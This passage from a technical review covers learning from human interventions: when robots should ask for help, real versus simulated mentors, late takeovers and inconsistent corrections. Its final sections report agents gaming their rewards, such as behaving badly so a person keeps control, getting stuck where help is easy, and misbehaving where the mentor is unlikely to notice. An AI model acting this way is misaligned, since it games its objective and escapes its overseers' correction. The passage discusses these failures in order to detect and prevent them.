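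A robot should also consider whether the person can help. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained an exploring robot on 134 recorded missions to predict how much progress it would make with and without help. The training still used a designed reward. In simulation and in a study with people supervising a physical robot, the learned policy explored more efficiently than a fixed rule, made fewer unnecessary requests and helped novices without slowing experts down.

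*UniIntervene++* (2026) trains a separate agent to decide when to intervene, what correction to make and when to return control. A person can still take over as a last resort.

### Real people and simulated mentors

Simulated mentors make experiments easier to repeat, but they can change which method looks best. In the AIM study, HG-DAgger succeeded in 61% of MetaDrive tests after about 900 steps of corrections from a neural network. In the PVP study, it succeeded in 5% after 39,000 steps of corrections from people. The set-ups differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but a method that copies its mentor has an advantage when the mentor is a consistent program.

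*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) had eight people experienced in remote control supervise a simulated robot arm on three tasks. They tended to take over when the robot had stopped making progress, rather than in response to a single bad action. Their corrections were often poor. On average, the action they chose implied 3.16 times as many steps to the goal as the best action, compared with 1.91 times for recorded demonstrations. In 30% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from the goal.

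The researchers then built a simulated mentor that intervenes when progress stalls. It ranked six learning methods in the same order as four real supervisors did, while simulated mentors that responded to single actions or intervened at random did not. Its timing was still unreliable, as only 17.5% of the interventions it predicted matched real ones.

Since corrections can be poor, Q-OIL gives the agent a bonus for trying them but judges the outcome by whether the task succeeds. It therefore needs a reward for success. On two tasks with a real two-armed robot, Q-OIL completed 50% of attempts at the first and 70% at the second, compared with 0% and 30% for the strongest baseline, and needed less human control. The results for the second task come from only ten attempts per method.

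### Late takeovers

A person who waits until the robot is in trouble produces examples of recovering from trouble but few of avoiding it. At ten decisions a second, a one-second delay lets ten bad actions go uncorrected, and PVP may treat them as acceptable. Signs of late takeovers include crashes just after the person steps in and recordings in which progress had stopped well before then.

Peng, Mo and colleagues bound the rate of bad actions during training. If the person misses a bad action on a fraction κ of steps, takes over on a fraction ψ, and makes a bad choice with probability ε when in control, the rate is at most κ + εψ. With κ = 1%, ψ = 20% and ε = 2%, the bound is 1.4%, mostly from missed takeovers rather than the person's own bad driving.

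Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, draw the agent's predicted path on the screen to help the person act earlier. If the person takes over, the program assumes that the same correction would also be better than the agent's action in the next few predicted states. The designer has to choose how many states to include, because the agent learns little about the danger ahead from too few, but with too many it may learn to keep steering left long after it has passed an obstacle.

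### Inconsistent mentors

Two people may pick up the same object from different sides, and one person may do both on different days. A network that copies them can average the two approaches and reach for the middle. This problem appears in the recordings as nearly identical states with conflicting corrections. The agent's error on the mentor's own examples may also stay high however much data it receives.

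A designer can measure this inconsistency by showing the mentor some earlier states again and counting how many answers change. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting labels, which suggests that such checks are worth the time. If answers conflict because there are two good ways to do the task, the mentors can agree on one, or the program can treat corrections as suggestions, as Q-OIL does.

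### Agents that stop asking too early

An agent may ask for help less often because it has improved or because it has become confident in a mistake. Several copies of a policy trained on the same data may all choose the same wrong action. The clearest sign of misplaced confidence is that the agent fails without first asking for help.

A designer can find such errors sooner by asking the mentor to review a random sample of steps where the agent didn't ask for help. If the mentor disagrees with the agent as often on those steps as on the others, the agent isn't asking for help where it's most likely to be wrong. The designer should repeat the check whenever the agent enters a new environment or learns a new strategy, since the Road Runner agent found its exploit only after millions of apparently safe frames.

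### Agents that rely on rescue

When Peng, Mo and colleagues gave the agent +1 for each step under human control, it learned nothing useful. This reward may seem to encourage the agent to act like the mentor, but the agent could get the most reward by behaving badly all the time, so that the person never let go of the controls. PVP avoids this by assigning +1 to the person's action and −1 to the agent's rejected one, so the agent does best by choosing the better action itself.

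A bonus can cause the same problem less directly. Reinforcement learning passes credit back to earlier steps, so a bonus for a takeover also raises the value of the mistake that led to it. Q-OIL prevents this by using a second value function, trained only on the task reward, to estimate what happens after each step. When Teegavarapu and colleagues removed this separation, success fell as the bonus grew.

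Jiang and colleagues' reward is also worth checking in the same way. The robot earns 1 for a step of progress on its own, but more than 6 when it asks for help and the help succeeds. Their robot still made fewer unnecessary requests, but another robot trained on a similar reward might learn to get stuck where help is easy to get.

An agent that relies on its mentor to rescue it keeps needing takeovers in the same places, and does much worse when tested alone than when supervised. *RLIF* (2023) discourages this by treating each takeover as a penalty, which also means the mentor's corrections don't have to be good. But an agent can also avoid the penalty by misbehaving where the mentor is unlikely to notice, so someone still needs to check the steps without takeovers.
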